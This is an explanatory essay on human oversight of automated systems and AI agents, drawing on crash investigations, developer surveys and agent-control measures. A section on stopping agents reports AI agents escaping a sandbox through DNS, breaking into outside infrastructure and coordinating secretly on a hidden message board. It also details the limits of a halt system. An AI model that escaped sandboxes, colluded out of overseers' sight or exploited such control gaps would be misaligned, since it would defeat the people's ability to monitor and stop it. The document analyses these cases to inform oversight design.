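Besides paying attention, a person who takes over needs *situation awareness*, which means knowing what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. Operators who control a plant by hand build this knowledge as they work. Bainbridge noted that some came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. A driver who has spent an hour looking out of the window may know no more than an operator who has just walked in, and has only a few seconds to catch up.

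Automation can also hide a fault until it is serious. A controller that keeps correcting for a slow leak will hold the pressure steady, so the dials look normal until the controller can't compensate. The person then takes over a plant that is already in trouble, and may not have practised manual control for months. For this reason, Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to fail obviously.

The last irony applies especially to AI. If a company uses a computer because it decides faster than people or weighs more information, no person can check its decisions as it makes them. The watcher can only judge whether the results look acceptable. A person supervising a refund agent that handles 20 claims a minute could notice an unusual hourly total, but probably not a forged photograph in one claim.

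### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car that Uber had fitted with an experimental driving system hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated, and most of what follows comes from its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

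Uber relied on the operator in the driver's seat to watch the road and the driving system, and to step in if a collision was likely. The car was on its second lap of an established test route and had been driving itself for about 19 minutes. The operator was looking down towards a phone.

| Seconds before impact | Rough distance at 45 mph | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 113 metres | The system first detects Herzberg |
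| 1.2 | 24 metres | The system identifies a bicycle moving into the car's path |
| About 1 | 20 metres | The operator looks back at the road |
| 0.2 | 4 metres | The system sounds an alert |
| 0.02 | Less than 1 metre | The operator begins to steer |

The car was still doing 39 mph when it hit her. An alert driver who needed a second and a half to react could have stopped in about 60 metres, and the NTSB also found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. An operator could therefore have met the time condition, but only if they were already watching.

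The system gave the operator no useful help. According to WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian*, it could not determine whether Herzberg was a pedestrian, a vehicle or a bicycle, and it was not designed to account for people crossing outside a marked crosswalk. Two months after the crash, KJZZ's *Preliminary Report* (2018) had already described the lack of a warning. The final report does record an alert, but it came far too late for anyone to use.

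Uber's engineers had deliberately built in part of this delay. When the system detected an emergency, it waited one second before braking hard or swerving, because the engineers worried that false alarms would make the car do so needlessly. If the car could no longer avoid the crash after that second, the system didn't brake hard and relied on the operator to act. Yet braking hard 1.2 seconds before impact, with no delay, would have brought the speed at impact below 20 mph. The NTSB criticised the decision to rule out emergency braking when a crash was unavoidable.

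The company had also removed two other protections. Uber switched off the Volvo's built-in collision warning and automatic emergency braking whenever its own system was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the crash with these features on. The car avoided Herzberg in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo was testing its own product, but the margin is large. The other protection was a second person in the car. Streetsblog USA, citing Bloomberg, reports that Uber had cut its test crews from two people to one five months before the crash.

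The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors. For a designer, the most useful finding is that long distraction is "a typical effect of automation complacency". If inattention is typical, Uber should have expected it, and a design that was safe only with an attentive operator needed a backup. After the crash, Uber made Volvo's safety features available again and went back to two people per car.

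### Earlier requests, better alarms and safe stops

A system can give a person more time by requesting a takeover before it reaches its limits. UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane-keeping on motorways, generally gives the driver at least ten seconds to respond to a planned request before the car begins to stop by itself. At 30 metres a second, the car travels 300 metres in that time. Some drivers in Eriksson and Stanton's simulator needed more than ten seconds, so the automatic stop is essential.

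Requesting a takeover early works well for limits the system can predict, such as the end of a mapped road, but much less well for hazards it misjudges. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes three increasingly demanding ways oversight can reduce harm. In the first, a person takes over when the system fails or reaches the limit of its competence. In the second, the person detects the system's errors, and in the third, the person and the system together do better than either could alone. That order seems right if the system signals its own failure. In Tempe it didn't, so the operator had to detect the error before taking over.

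Still, the Uber system could have used the fact that it had tracked an object near the road for more than four seconds without settling on a classification. A rule to slow down and alert the operator in such cases would have lengthened T considerably. It would also have caused many pointless slowdowns, and every false alert makes the operator take the next one less seriously.

Alarms raise the same problem. Suppose one driving situation in 10,000 is dangerous, and an alarm sounds in 99% of the dangerous situations and 1% of the safe ones. In a million situations, it sounds about 10,100 times, but only 99 of these alarms are real, so a person who ignores the alarm when it sounds will be right about 99% of the time.

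The usual remedy is to set alarms for consequences instead of for every irregularity. A collision warning sounds when the car is closing on something too fast, whatever the object is and however the driving software has classified it. In the shop, an alarm for total refunds above €2,000 in an hour would be more useful than one for every claim that the agent flags as doubtful. An alarm also has to sound while the person can still act, so its timing has to be based on a realistic takeover time. Alarms can also fail, and Bainbridge asked who notices when they do, since an operator who relies on an alarm won't be watching the dials.

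Where people can't react in time, Bainbridge thought the response had to be automatic, whatever it cost. An automatic response requires a *safe state*, a condition that the system can reach by itself and stay in without causing harm. The refund agent can reach one easily by stopping payments and leaving the claims in a queue. It is harder for a car, which can brake but is still a hazard if it stops in a fast lane.

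A safe state can also be wrong for the situation. In San Francisco in October 2023, a human-driven car threw a pedestrian into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which investigated for Cruise, found that the taxi had misclassified the collision as a side impact. Pulling over is sensible after most minor collisions, but the taxi had not detected that someone was underneath it.

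### Remote helpers for driverless taxis

Driverless taxis have no driver to take over, so their operators use remote staff. One option is to let a remote driver steer. The time condition is harder for this person to meet, because video takes time to reach them and their commands take time to travel back. At 30 metres a second, a car travels 15 metres during a total delay of half a second, plus the distance it covers while the remote driver reacts. If the connection drops, the car has no driver.

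Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Alphabet, mainly uses remote staff as advisers. Its 2024 post *Fleet response* compares the arrangement to phoning a friend. When a car encounters something confusing, such as an unusual set of traffic cones, it can send a question to a remote assistant, who sees the camera images and answers or suggests a path. The car still drives itself, can reject the suggestion, and brakes in an emergency without waiting for an answer.

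This arrangement relaxes the time condition because the car handles whatever must happen within seconds, and a person helps with questions that can wait while the car is stopped or moving slowly. It also lets a few people serve a large fleet. In a February 2026 letter to US Senator Edward Markey, Waymo said it had about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide at any time, for roughly 3,000 cars. That is about one assistant for every 43 cars, so the assistants can't watch each car continuously.

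The system works only if the cars don't all ask for help at once. Suppose each of the 3,000 cars asks one question an hour and each answer takes a minute. The 70 assistants can answer 4,200 questions an hour, which is enough. If the rate doubles to two questions an hour, 1,800 questions are still unanswered at the end of the first hour. A similar backlog formed in December 2025, when a power cut put out traffic lights across San Francisco. Waymo said its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but that a surge in requests for confirmation created a backlog, and some cars waited long enough to add to the congestion. This happened even though each car was in a reasonably safe state. An operator who plans staffing from an average day will have too few assistants during a surge like this, when they are needed most.

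Advice can also be wrong. According to the NTSB's preliminary findings on an incident in Austin in January 2026, a Waymo car sent a query to a remote assistant about whether the vehicle ahead was a school bus with its signals active. The assistant wrongly answered no, and the car drove past the stopped bus. The assistant had time to think, so the time condition was met. But like any other reviewer, the assistant had to judge the case from what the screen showed, and the car's ability to reject advice didn't prevent the error.

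### Stopping AI agents at scale

An AI company may run thousands of agents at once, far more than its staff could watch. In September 2026, an OpenAI agent working on a training task found a gap in its restricted environment and sent questions to an outside chatbot through DNS, the system that matches internet names with addresses. Automated monitoring flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news summary of OpenAI's safety measures. OpenAI stopped the job after two and a half hours. Stan's *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (2026) notes that US lawmakers were pushing for AI "kill switches" at the time.

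In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described Control Room, a central system that can stop a research job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. Each time a job requests more output from a model, the software that runs the models checks whether the job still has permission. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains that a halt order marks the job as stopped, so the software rejects its next request. The delay comes from a cache, a temporary store of earlier permissions, and OpenAI is trying to eliminate it.

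This is stronger than a stop button in each program for two reasons. The check happens where the models run, so it doesn't depend on individual researchers remembering to build a stop button. And as OpenAI's *Control Room* explains, model output also stops if Control Room itself goes down, so an agent gains nothing by disabling it. This matters because OpenAI's models broke into part of the company's own research infrastructure in July. The safeguard already covers all research jobs that use OpenAI's most advanced models, and the company is extending it to its other research jobs.

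The 35 seconds cover only the last step in the time condition, after someone has decided to stop the agent. In the September case, more than two hours passed between the start of the human review and the stop. If most of that time went on working out what the agent was doing and whether to stop it, a faster halt would have made little difference. Noticing a problem can take even longer, and a stop control can't help until someone does. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that before the July break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, OpenAI's agents had worked together for months through a message board that staff didn't know about.

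Thirty-five seconds is also a long time for a large group of agents. An agent that issues a command every two seconds can issue 17 more before the halt takes effect. OpenAI has used 10,000 agents on a single mathematical problem, and a group of that size could issue about 175,000 commands at the same pace. The halt can't undo earlier commands. It blocks only the model's output, so a program that an agent has already started may keep running until something else ends it. The halt also wouldn't affect a copy of the model on someone else's computers.

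The control can end a harm that builds up over minutes or hours, such as a long intrusion or a slow data leak, if a person or an automated system gives the order early enough. OpenAI has therefore automated the most urgent decision. If monitoring detects that a model in training has reached the internet, the system calls the security staff and stops the job without waiting for them. People set that rule in advance and can revise it.

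An automatic stop suits research because wrongly halting a training job mostly wastes time and computing power. An agent halfway through moving a hospital's patient records could do more damage by stopping than by finishing. Control Room connects all the research jobs in which OpenAI runs a model, while the company's public services have separate shutdown procedures. A deployer that wants a similar control for its own agents would first have to work out what state an abrupt stop would leave each kind of job in.

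## Fitting involvement to the user, the stakes and the tolerance for risk

Many AI agents have settings for how much they may do alone. Often the user decides when the agent waits for approval, when it acts and reports, and when nobody checks its work. Most of the evidence on how users choose comes from software developers, who have worked with agents longer than most people.

### What developers say they want

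In *You Shall Not Pass!*, Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues (2026) analysed answers from 448 Microsoft developers, who described in their own words where they wanted AI in their work and what they didn't want it to handle. Three language models sorted 1,535 answers onto a five-level scale by majority vote, using the highest level the developer would accept for the task. Two researchers coded a sample by hand and agreed closely with the result.

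| Level | What the AI does | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| 1. None | Nothing | Everything |
| 2. Decision support | Suggests | Decides and does the work |
| 3. Consensual | Does the work | Signs off before it takes effect |
| 4. Monitored | Decides and acts | Can veto |
| 5. Full automation | Decides and acts | Little or nothing |

Two steps on this scale matter most. The action boundary lies between levels 2 and 3, where the developer begins to let AI produce the work. The decision boundary lies between levels 3 and 4, where the developer's sign-off becomes optional, which in Baum and Laux's terms replaces a gate with a switch. Developers stayed at level 3 or below in 74% of the answers, and accepted level 4 in 10% and level 5 in 16%.

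The researchers then estimated which factors made a developer more or less likely to cross each boundary. Each odds ratio compares developers or tasks one standard deviation apart on a factor, and a ratio above 1 means crossing is more likely as that factor increases. Asterisks mark statistically significant results.

| Higher score on | Letting AI act | Letting AI decide |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling accountable for the task | 0.82* | 0.91 |
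| Identifying with the task | 0.89 | 0.78* |
| Mental demands of the task | 0.97 | 1.20* |
| Experience with AI | 1.27 | 1.29* |
| Tolerance for risk | 1.40 | 1.46* |

These effects are modest. If a developer had a 26% chance of letting AI decide, an odds ratio of 1.46 would raise that chance to about 34%. If a developer had a 50% chance of letting AI act, feeling more accountable would lower it to about 45%.

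Choudhuri and colleagues conclude that the two boundaries depend on different feelings. The evidence is strongest for demanding work, which had almost no effect on whether developers let AI act but made them more willing to let it decide. It is weaker for accountability, because the two estimates (0.82 and 0.91) are close, even though only one is significant. Accountability also didn't significantly predict the overall level that developers accepted.

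*AI Where It Matters*, an earlier paper by Choudhuri, Badea and colleagues (2025), found that developers who felt more accountable for a task were more open to AI help with it and used AI more. The two findings are compatible, since someone who is accountable for code may welcome a second opinion on it and still want to write it personally. Both papers report 8,000 invitations and 1,193 responses, so they almost certainly draw on the same survey, which went out in July 2025. Developers have since used much more capable agents for more than a year, and their preferences may have changed.

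The effect of demanding work is a concern if users are to choose how involved to be. Overloaded employees have good reason to want fewer decisions, but the agent doesn't make fewer mistakes when they are busy.

Developers also accepted different levels of AI autonomy for different kinds of work. Compared with coding and similar tasks, the odds of accepting a higher level were about two-thirds higher for testing, code review and security. They were 58% lower for design and planning, and 67% lower for a group of tasks that included mentoring and communication. But the type of task and all the measured feelings and traits together explained only 7% of the variation. Adding each developer's general tendency to accept more or less autonomy raised this to 49%. Two colleagues with the same task and similar attitudes could therefore want quite different levels of involvement.

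### What developers do

For *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026. The developers rated how independently their agents worked in 11 activities, from 1 (close supervision) to 5 (independent work). For testing, 53% gave a 4 or 5, compared with 34% for planning. But 12% supervised their agents closely even in testing, and 13% let them plan independently.

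Differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variance in these ratings, while differences between activities explained 2.1%. The remaining 70.3% includes measurement error and differences in how individual developers treat particular activities, so developers may still adjust to the task, each in their own way. The type of activity is also a poor measure of risk, since testing a video game and testing a pacemaker both count as testing.

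Of the 203 developers, 65 worked on systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm. These 65 reported approving agent actions without close review more often than the other developers did for six of seven types of action. Among developers who had heard of security or privacy problems with agents, 70% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who reported no such knowledge. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents.

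A single survey can't explain this. Developers of safety-critical systems may get more prompts, or may work in sandboxes where a careless approval does little damage. Approving a familiar command at a glance can also be sensible. Some developers may have shifted their attention from approving actions to watching the agent, since 57% of the whole sample said they watched its output and stepped in when needed. But an organisation can't assume from these results that people who work on safety-critical systems will choose closer oversight on their own.

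Developers who gave agents more independence also tended to approve more actions without close review, and they were no more likely to use safeguards such as restricted access.

### Skilled monitoring or habit

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used records of real sessions with Claude Code. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval about 20% of the time. By 750 sessions, the share had risen to over 40%. Interruptions also became more common with experience, rising from 5% of turns to about 9%. (A turn lasts from the moment the agent starts working until it stops.)

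Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise. New users approve each action beforehand, so they rarely need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong, and they may have a better sense of when that is necessary.

Habit would also explain these figures. Users may have tired of the prompts, and their interruptions may have little to do with safety. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or corrections. The second, at 17%, was that the agent was slow, stuck or excessive. None of the five most common reasons was to stop a dangerous action. Similarly, in the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% of developers said they stepped in because the agent had misunderstood the task, but only 34% because it was about to run a risky or destructive command. By the summer of 2026, Anthropic reported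 that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions started in a mode that skips permission prompts.

There are also more mundane explanations, some of which Anthropic lists. Experienced users may take on harder tasks that need more of their input. Manual approval was the default at the time, so some people may have been switching off a setting they had never wanted. The experienced users were also unusually heavy users. The study counted only people who had signed up after 19 September 2025 and was published five months after that date, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. People who used the agent that much may have trusted it more from the start.

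The size of the change is also open to interpretation. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* summarised the same data as showing that experienced users give agents more freedom without intervening much more often. Interruptions nearly doubled, but only from one turn in 20 to one in 11.

To tell skill from habit, researchers would need to know what the agent was doing when people interrupted it and when they didn't. Skilled monitors should stop an agent soon after it goes wrong and mostly leave it alone otherwise. Anthropic's trial with planted commands can't show whether people do this, because it tested people who were answering prompts. Even if programmers do monitor well, other users may not. Programmers can test code before they release it, but in many fields checking an agent's output takes as much expertise as producing it.

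The agent and the task also affect how much the agent does independently. Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On Anthropic's public API, which other companies use to build on its models, human involvement instead fell as tasks became more complex. People had some part in at most 87% of agent actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on highly complex ones. Approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, so involvement can shrink even if no one has decided that the task needs less of it.

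### Five roles for the user

To choose settings deliberately, an organisation needs names for them. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels by the role the user plays. The shop's refund agent could work at any of them.

| Role | What the user does | In the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Directs the work and calls on the agent for help | The employee handles the claim and asks the agent to find the order |
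| Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work, and can take over | The agent checks the order while the employee examines the photograph |
| Consultant | Gives advice and preferences while the agent leads | The agent asks what the shop usually offers for a broken kettle, then handles the claim |
| Approver | Responds when the agent is stuck or needs consent | The agent pays small refunds and asks about large ones |
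| Observer | Can watch the agent and switch it off | The agent settles every claim and the employee reads the log |

Feng and colleagues treat the user's level of involvement as a design decision, separate from the agent's ability. A developer can make a very capable agent consult the user at every stage, or let a simple one run alone on a narrow task. They suggest the operator role for high-stakes work that takes expertise, and the approver role for tasks with many low-stakes decisions. The approver does less than anyone on their scale except the observer, although companies often present human approval as the cautious option. Feng and colleagues worry that approvers will disengage and start to rubber-stamp decisions. They think the risks of making the user an observer will usually outweigh the benefits, except perhaps in a closed environment or where people's interventions demonstrably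 make the results worse.

Two other publications have adopted these roles. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) uses them to classify agents already on the market, and *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for agents that organisations build for themselves, requires stricter governance as autonomy rises. But they describe the approver differently. In the index, the agent turns to the user only when it meets an obstacle, while in TrustX it asks for consent in specified risk scenarios. An agent that asks only when it lacks a password is much less restricted than one that asks before spending $5,000. A company that calls its staff "approvers" therefore still has to list which actions need their approval.

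Level numbers cause more confusion than names because the same number can mean different things on different scales. At level 4 of the scale used by Choudhuri and colleagues, the AI acts unless the developer vetoes it, whereas at level 4 of Feng and colleagues' scale, the user is an approver, whose consent the agent needs for some actions. Names can be confusing too. Wu and colleagues first used the five roles in their survey, but pilot participants found them slow and hard to interpret, so the researchers switched to a plain scale from close supervision to independent work. A settings screen would probably be clearer with a direct description, such as "pays refunds under $50 without asking".

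All five roles describe the person using the agent but leave out who loses money when the agent is wrong, which matters a great deal in deciding who should choose the role.

### When users should choose for themselves

Letting users choose makes most sense when the same person suffers both the interruptions and the mistakes. Suppose a sole trader lets the refund agent pay claims of up to $100 with the trader's own money. With the better reviewer from the earlier example, checking a $100 refund is worthwhile only if the agent gets more than about 8% of such refunds wrong. If it gets 2% wrong, the trader is better off reading a log in the evening and undoing the mistakes. A more anxious trader could still check every refund, at an average net cost of $3.76 each, and others would have little reason to object.

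The trader has to understand what is at stake, though. A limit of $100 per refund doesn't limit the total. If a fraudster finds a false claim that the agent accepts, and uses it to get 80 refunds of $100 overnight, the trader loses $8,000. So the trader also needs a daily cap and a way to reverse payments that still works by the time they read the log.

Software can help users understand what they are permitting. According to Anthropic, Claude Code offers the option "don't ask again" only if the prompt can show everything that the new rule would allow. Users may still accept the rule without reading it.

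Developers ask for much the same protections. When Wu and colleagues asked developers what would make them grant agents more autonomy, 66% of the 175 usable answers mentioned reliability, and 59% mentioned limits on what the agent could do, a clear view of its actions, or a way to reverse them. With all of these in place, a user who bears the loss can safely choose how much autonomy to grant.

Suppose a bank adapts the agent to handle requests to move money out of customers' accounts. A wrong approval sends $5,000 of a customer's money to a fraudster. A wrong rejection delays a genuine payment and costs $40, as in the shop. With the same reviewer at $3 per check, checking is worthwhile if the agent gets more than about one payment in 600 wrong. If the reviewer catches only 13.6% of errors, the rate in Anthropic's trial, checking is still worthwhile above about one in 136.

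The clerk who supervises the agent weighs each check differently, because it takes the clerk's time and effort while the $5,000 belongs to somebody else. A clerk with a high tolerance for risk would accept that risk on the customer's behalf, and an overworked clerk would have a reason to hand over more decisions at the wrong time. The clerk's preference is useful for judging the workload, but it can't justify leaving out the check.

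The bank may make the same mistake as the clerk. Suppose customers bear most of the loss from wrong payments, so each wrong payment costs the bank only $200 in complaints. At a 2% error rate, a check would save the bank $2.40 on average and cost $4.96, so the bank would skip it. The loss in the cost rule therefore has to include the customer's loss as well as the organisation's. Legal responsibility can bring the organisation's loss closer to the customer's, but the customer needs the protection even when the law doesn't do this.

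Even a worthwhile check may not reduce losses enough. If the agent got 2% of these payments wrong, a reviewer who caught 60% of the errors would still leave an average loss of $40 per payment. No bank should accept that, so the bank would have to limit the agent to smaller payments or find a better agent.

Sometimes the person at risk can choose how much human involvement there is. The bank could let each customer decide which payments need their confirmation. Some customers will underestimate the risk of fraud, so the bank would still need a minimum for everyone. Patients may find it even harder to judge how closely a doctor should check an AI's reading of their scan. Bystanders usually get no choice. Elaine Herzberg, for example, had no say in whether Uber's test car carried one operator or two.

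In its usage study, Anthropic argues against rules that require a person to approve every action, because they create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. The low catch rate in its later trial supports that view. But a minimum level of protection doesn't have to rely on approval prompts. The bank could hold large payments for an hour, have a separate system screen them, and send suspicious ones to a trained team. The clerk wouldn't have to click through 200 requests a day, but couldn't switch the protection off.

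A user may also want more involvement than the risk requires. Some Microsoft developers wanted to keep writing code because they enjoyed it, even where they thought AI could do it. Enjoyment is a legitimate reason to keep a task, and an employer might accept somewhat slower work to keep good staff. But a clerk who insists on checking every small payment delays customers' money and will reject some genuine payments. The bank should usually let staff add checks, but it may need to limit the delay.

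### Who sets the level

The provider, the organisation that deploys an agent, and the user can normally each set its level of autonomy. Anthropic's *Our framework for developing safe and trustworthy agents* expects oversight to be partly built in and partly adjustable, and gives the example of a company that would want to approve an agent's plans to cancel subscriptions.

The provider chooses the default, which applies even to people who never think about how involved they want to be. Claude Code's switch to auto mode, for instance, applied to team subscribers unless an administrator or user had already chosen another mode. A provider can also build in limits that ordinary permission doesn't lift. Claude Code's automated check is meant never to approve sending a user's code or passwords to an outside destination. This limit constrains the agent more than the user, who can still leave auto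 mode or run the command personally.

In Claude Code, an organisation's administrator can fix the starting mode, disable the mode that skips prompts, and block access to files that contain passwords. Anthropic provides a sample policy that makes the program ignore any permission rules written by users. Without such a policy, the program combines rules from different levels. The organisation's rules rank highest, but an "allow" rule at any level can't cancel a "never" rule at another. Users can add their own "never" rules and disable the mode that skips prompts for themselves.

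This arrangement suits the bank because a clerk can tighten the limits but not loosen them. But it doesn't guarantee that the organisation's limits are cautious. Garner Health, for example, used the same controls to make auto mode the default for all 550 of its employees.

A user shouldn't be able to loosen a setting that protects other people from a serious loss, or one that other people need in order to notice and stop a mistake. For the bank's clerk, the division might look like this:

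| Setting | The clerk may | The clerk may not |
|---|---|---|
| Payment size that triggers a check | Lower it | Raise it |
| Daily total that the agent may pay | Lower it | Raise it |
| Access to customers' records | Narrow it | Widen it |
| Log of the agent's actions | Add notes | Delete entries or turn it off |
| Stop control | Use it | Disable it |
| Layout, reminders and order of the queue | Change them freely | – |

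The log belongs on this list because few people keep one voluntarily. Only 20% of the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey logged or audited their agents' actions. The sole trader is both the organisation and the user, so could reasonably loosen the two payment limits. But the trader's agent can read customers' addresses and orders. A leak would harm those customers, so the trader shouldn't be free to decide how much access the agent has to their records.

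Limits also need technical enforcement. Anthropic advises organisations to store the settings where the operating system can stop users from editing them. Settings stored this way don't apply to sessions that run on Anthropic's servers, so an organisation that also uses those sessions needs a second set. Individuals have less protection because, without organisational settings or a company login, an extension they install can approve an action that their own "never" rule forbids. A sole trader who relies on such a rule has to be careful about extensions.

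Strict limits can backfire if they interrupt people too often. The payroll company Gusto adopted auto mode because constant prompts were pushing its engineers towards skipping permission checks. An organisation is more likely to keep its staff's cooperation if it fixes a few limits on the most harmful actions and leaves the rest adjustable. Because individual habits vary so much, Wu and colleagues recommend that teams agree on which actions may go ahead freely, which need approval, and who checks the effects.

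Feng and colleagues propose autonomy certificates as a further layer. An outside body would test an agent and certify the highest level of autonomy at which it may operate with a particular model, set of tools and environment. The developer would have to renew the certificate whenever one of these changed, which for some products could be every few weeks. The certificate could stop providers and organisations, as well as users, from raising the agent's autonomy above the certified level. A certificate for the refund agent would also have to distinguish between the trader and the bank, even if both ran the same model with the same tools.

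## Who is responsible, and what authority and time they have

A bank can set strict limits on an AI agent that handles payments without settling who is responsible for a bad payment. Suppose it assigns a clerk to review the agent's requests, and the clerk approves a $5,000 transfer to a fraudster after ten seconds because another 200 requests are waiting. The log shows the clerk's name beside the approval, but not who set the clerk's daily target, who chose what appeared on the screen, or who decided that the agent was good enough to use.

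### Blame without control

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who is blamed when an automated system fails, although they had little control over it. The name comes from the crumple zone at the front of a car, which folds in a crash to protect the people inside. Blaming the person similarly protects the reputation of the technology and its makers.

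One of Elish's examples is the accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, where a reactor partly melted down in March 1979. Operators had shut off the backup pumps because they thought too much water was flowing. The control room had no direct reading of the cooling water, so the operators judged it from another tank, which stayed full throughout. Managers had known for weeks about trouble with the pipe whose blockage started the accident, but had kept the reactor running. Two weeks after the accident, a *Los Angeles Times* headline blamed it mainly on human error.

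Another example is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, so the autopilot disconnected and the pilots had to fly manually. One of them raised the nose of the plane when he should have lowered it. The angle became so extreme that the computer treated its readings as invalid and the stall warning stopped. Each time a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the warning came back. Airbus knew that these sensors could ice up and had begun to replace them, but not yet on this plane. American news reports still opened with the pilots' errors.

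Elish traces part of the problem to how regulators certify autopilots. They count an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the handover goes wrong, the autopilot has still met its standard, so only the pilot can be said to have failed.

The operators and pilots did make serious mistakes, but Elish argues that they got far more blame than their limited control warranted. The argument rests on press coverage of a few famous accidents, so it can't show how often this happens, and Elish gives a counterexample. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents, and newspapers blamed the computer. The technicians had no way to see the fault, and investigators had already traced it to the manufacturer by the time the story became public, nearly two years after the first overdose.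 Operators seem more likely to be blamed when an accident is sudden and public and they had some visible chance to prevent it.

An approval step creates that kind of visible chance and records who had it and when. Chiodo and colleagues point out that when a person works closely with an AI system and answers its questions throughout, each answer changes what the system does next, so it may be impossible to work out afterwards whose contribution caused an error. If the person only says yes or no at the end, their part is easy to identify, so the reviewer with the least influence is the easiest to blame. After the Tempe crash, for instance, the car's operator bore all the criminal liability and Uber bore none.

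Chiodo and colleagues suggest that courts could learn from British asbestos cases. Workers who had breathed in asbestos at several jobs couldn't prove which employer's fibres had made them ill. In 2006 the House of Lords made each employer pay damages in proportion to its share of the exposure. Parliament changed the rule the same year for mesothelioma, the cancer in question, so that victims could claim the full amount from any one employer. Exposure can be estimated from years of work, but nobody has a similar measure for dividing responsibility for a bad payment between a software company, a bank and a clerk. Any split would involve a good deal of guesswork, though even a rough one would be fairer than making the clerk pay for all of it.

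Reviewers should still bear some responsibility, which can make people more careful. A clerk who has the time and information to check payments but approves them without looking has done the job badly. It is hard to tell that clerk from one who lacked the time or information to check.

### Green's case against oversight policies

Green (2021) goes further than Elish, arguing in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that the policies themselves do harm. Green examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven call for human input that is "meaningful". Green uses "oversight" more narrowly than usual, to mean a person's judgment at the moment an algorithm gives a particular output.

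Green's first objection is that people can't do what these policies expect. Police in London judged live facial recognition matches to be correct three times as often as they actually were. American judges, by contrast, often overrule risk scores, but typically to detain people whose scores favored release. They are also often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score. Telling officials to rely less on the algorithm would not be enough, because many of their overrides make matters worse.

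The second objection is that a promise of oversight makes a bad system acceptable. In Detroit, police arrested a man solely because of a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong. The three companies behind the system and the police chief blamed the investigators, and the department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. Yet the chief had also said the system was wrong 96% of the time. At that rate, detectives would have to reject 24 of every 25 matches, and the people who chose to give them such a tool made a more important decision than the detectives did.

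Green finds the same evasion in a Wisconsin case about COMPAS, software that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again. The state's supreme court allowed judges to consider the score in sentencing as long as they used their own discretion, and it upheld the defendant's sentence because the judge would have imposed it without the score. There is no reason to use the score if it is not allowed to change any sentence, and if it does change some, the court's worries about its errors still apply.

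Green would replace these policies with what he calls institutional oversight. Before a government agency adopts an algorithm for important decisions, it would have to publish a written case that the algorithm is suitable and that any human oversight works. Some uses, such as facial recognition by police, would be banned however accurate the algorithm became. For the rest, the right mix of human and algorithmic decision-making depends on how trustworthy the algorithm is and how much the decision requires judgment about individual circumstances.

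| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Less trustworthy algorithm | Mainly or only people, with the algorithm where research shows a benefit | Only people |
| More trustworthy algorithm | Mainly or only the algorithm | Mainly or only people, with the algorithm where research shows a benefit |

Where people and the algorithm would work together, the agency would first test the combination with laypeople in a laboratory, then with the officials who would use it, and would keep monitoring it after adoption. The public or an elected body would also have to approve the plan. In Cambridge, Massachusetts, city departments already can't use surveillance technology until the city council has discussed and approved it.

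Defenders of oversight accept much of Green's evidence but not the conclusion that people can't do the job. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), Sterz and colleagues describe the research as mixed and see that as a reason to work out when oversight is effective. In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), Crootof, Kaminski and Price want the law to regulate the person and the machine as one system. They criticise lawmakers who add a person to a system hoping to combine the strengths of both, which is the reasoning behind Fitts's list of 1951. A person might be there to correct errors, explain a decision or take responsibility for it, and each role needs different support.

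Green replies that even perfect reviewers would only make sure that an algorithm works as intended, and would make an unjust use of it harder to oppose. That seems right for the uses Green would ban. In ordinary cases, the two sides disagree less than they seem to. The Swedish mammography trial found that radiologists working with AI did well, which is the kind of evidence Green wants agencies to collect. The two sides disagree mainly about what to do when no such evidence exists. Green would keep the algorithm out, which is safer if the algorithm is bad. But Green also cites studies in which algorithms were more accurate and fairer than officials, and in those cases people would keep suffering from the officials' mistakes while the agency ran its tests.

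### What a reviewer needs

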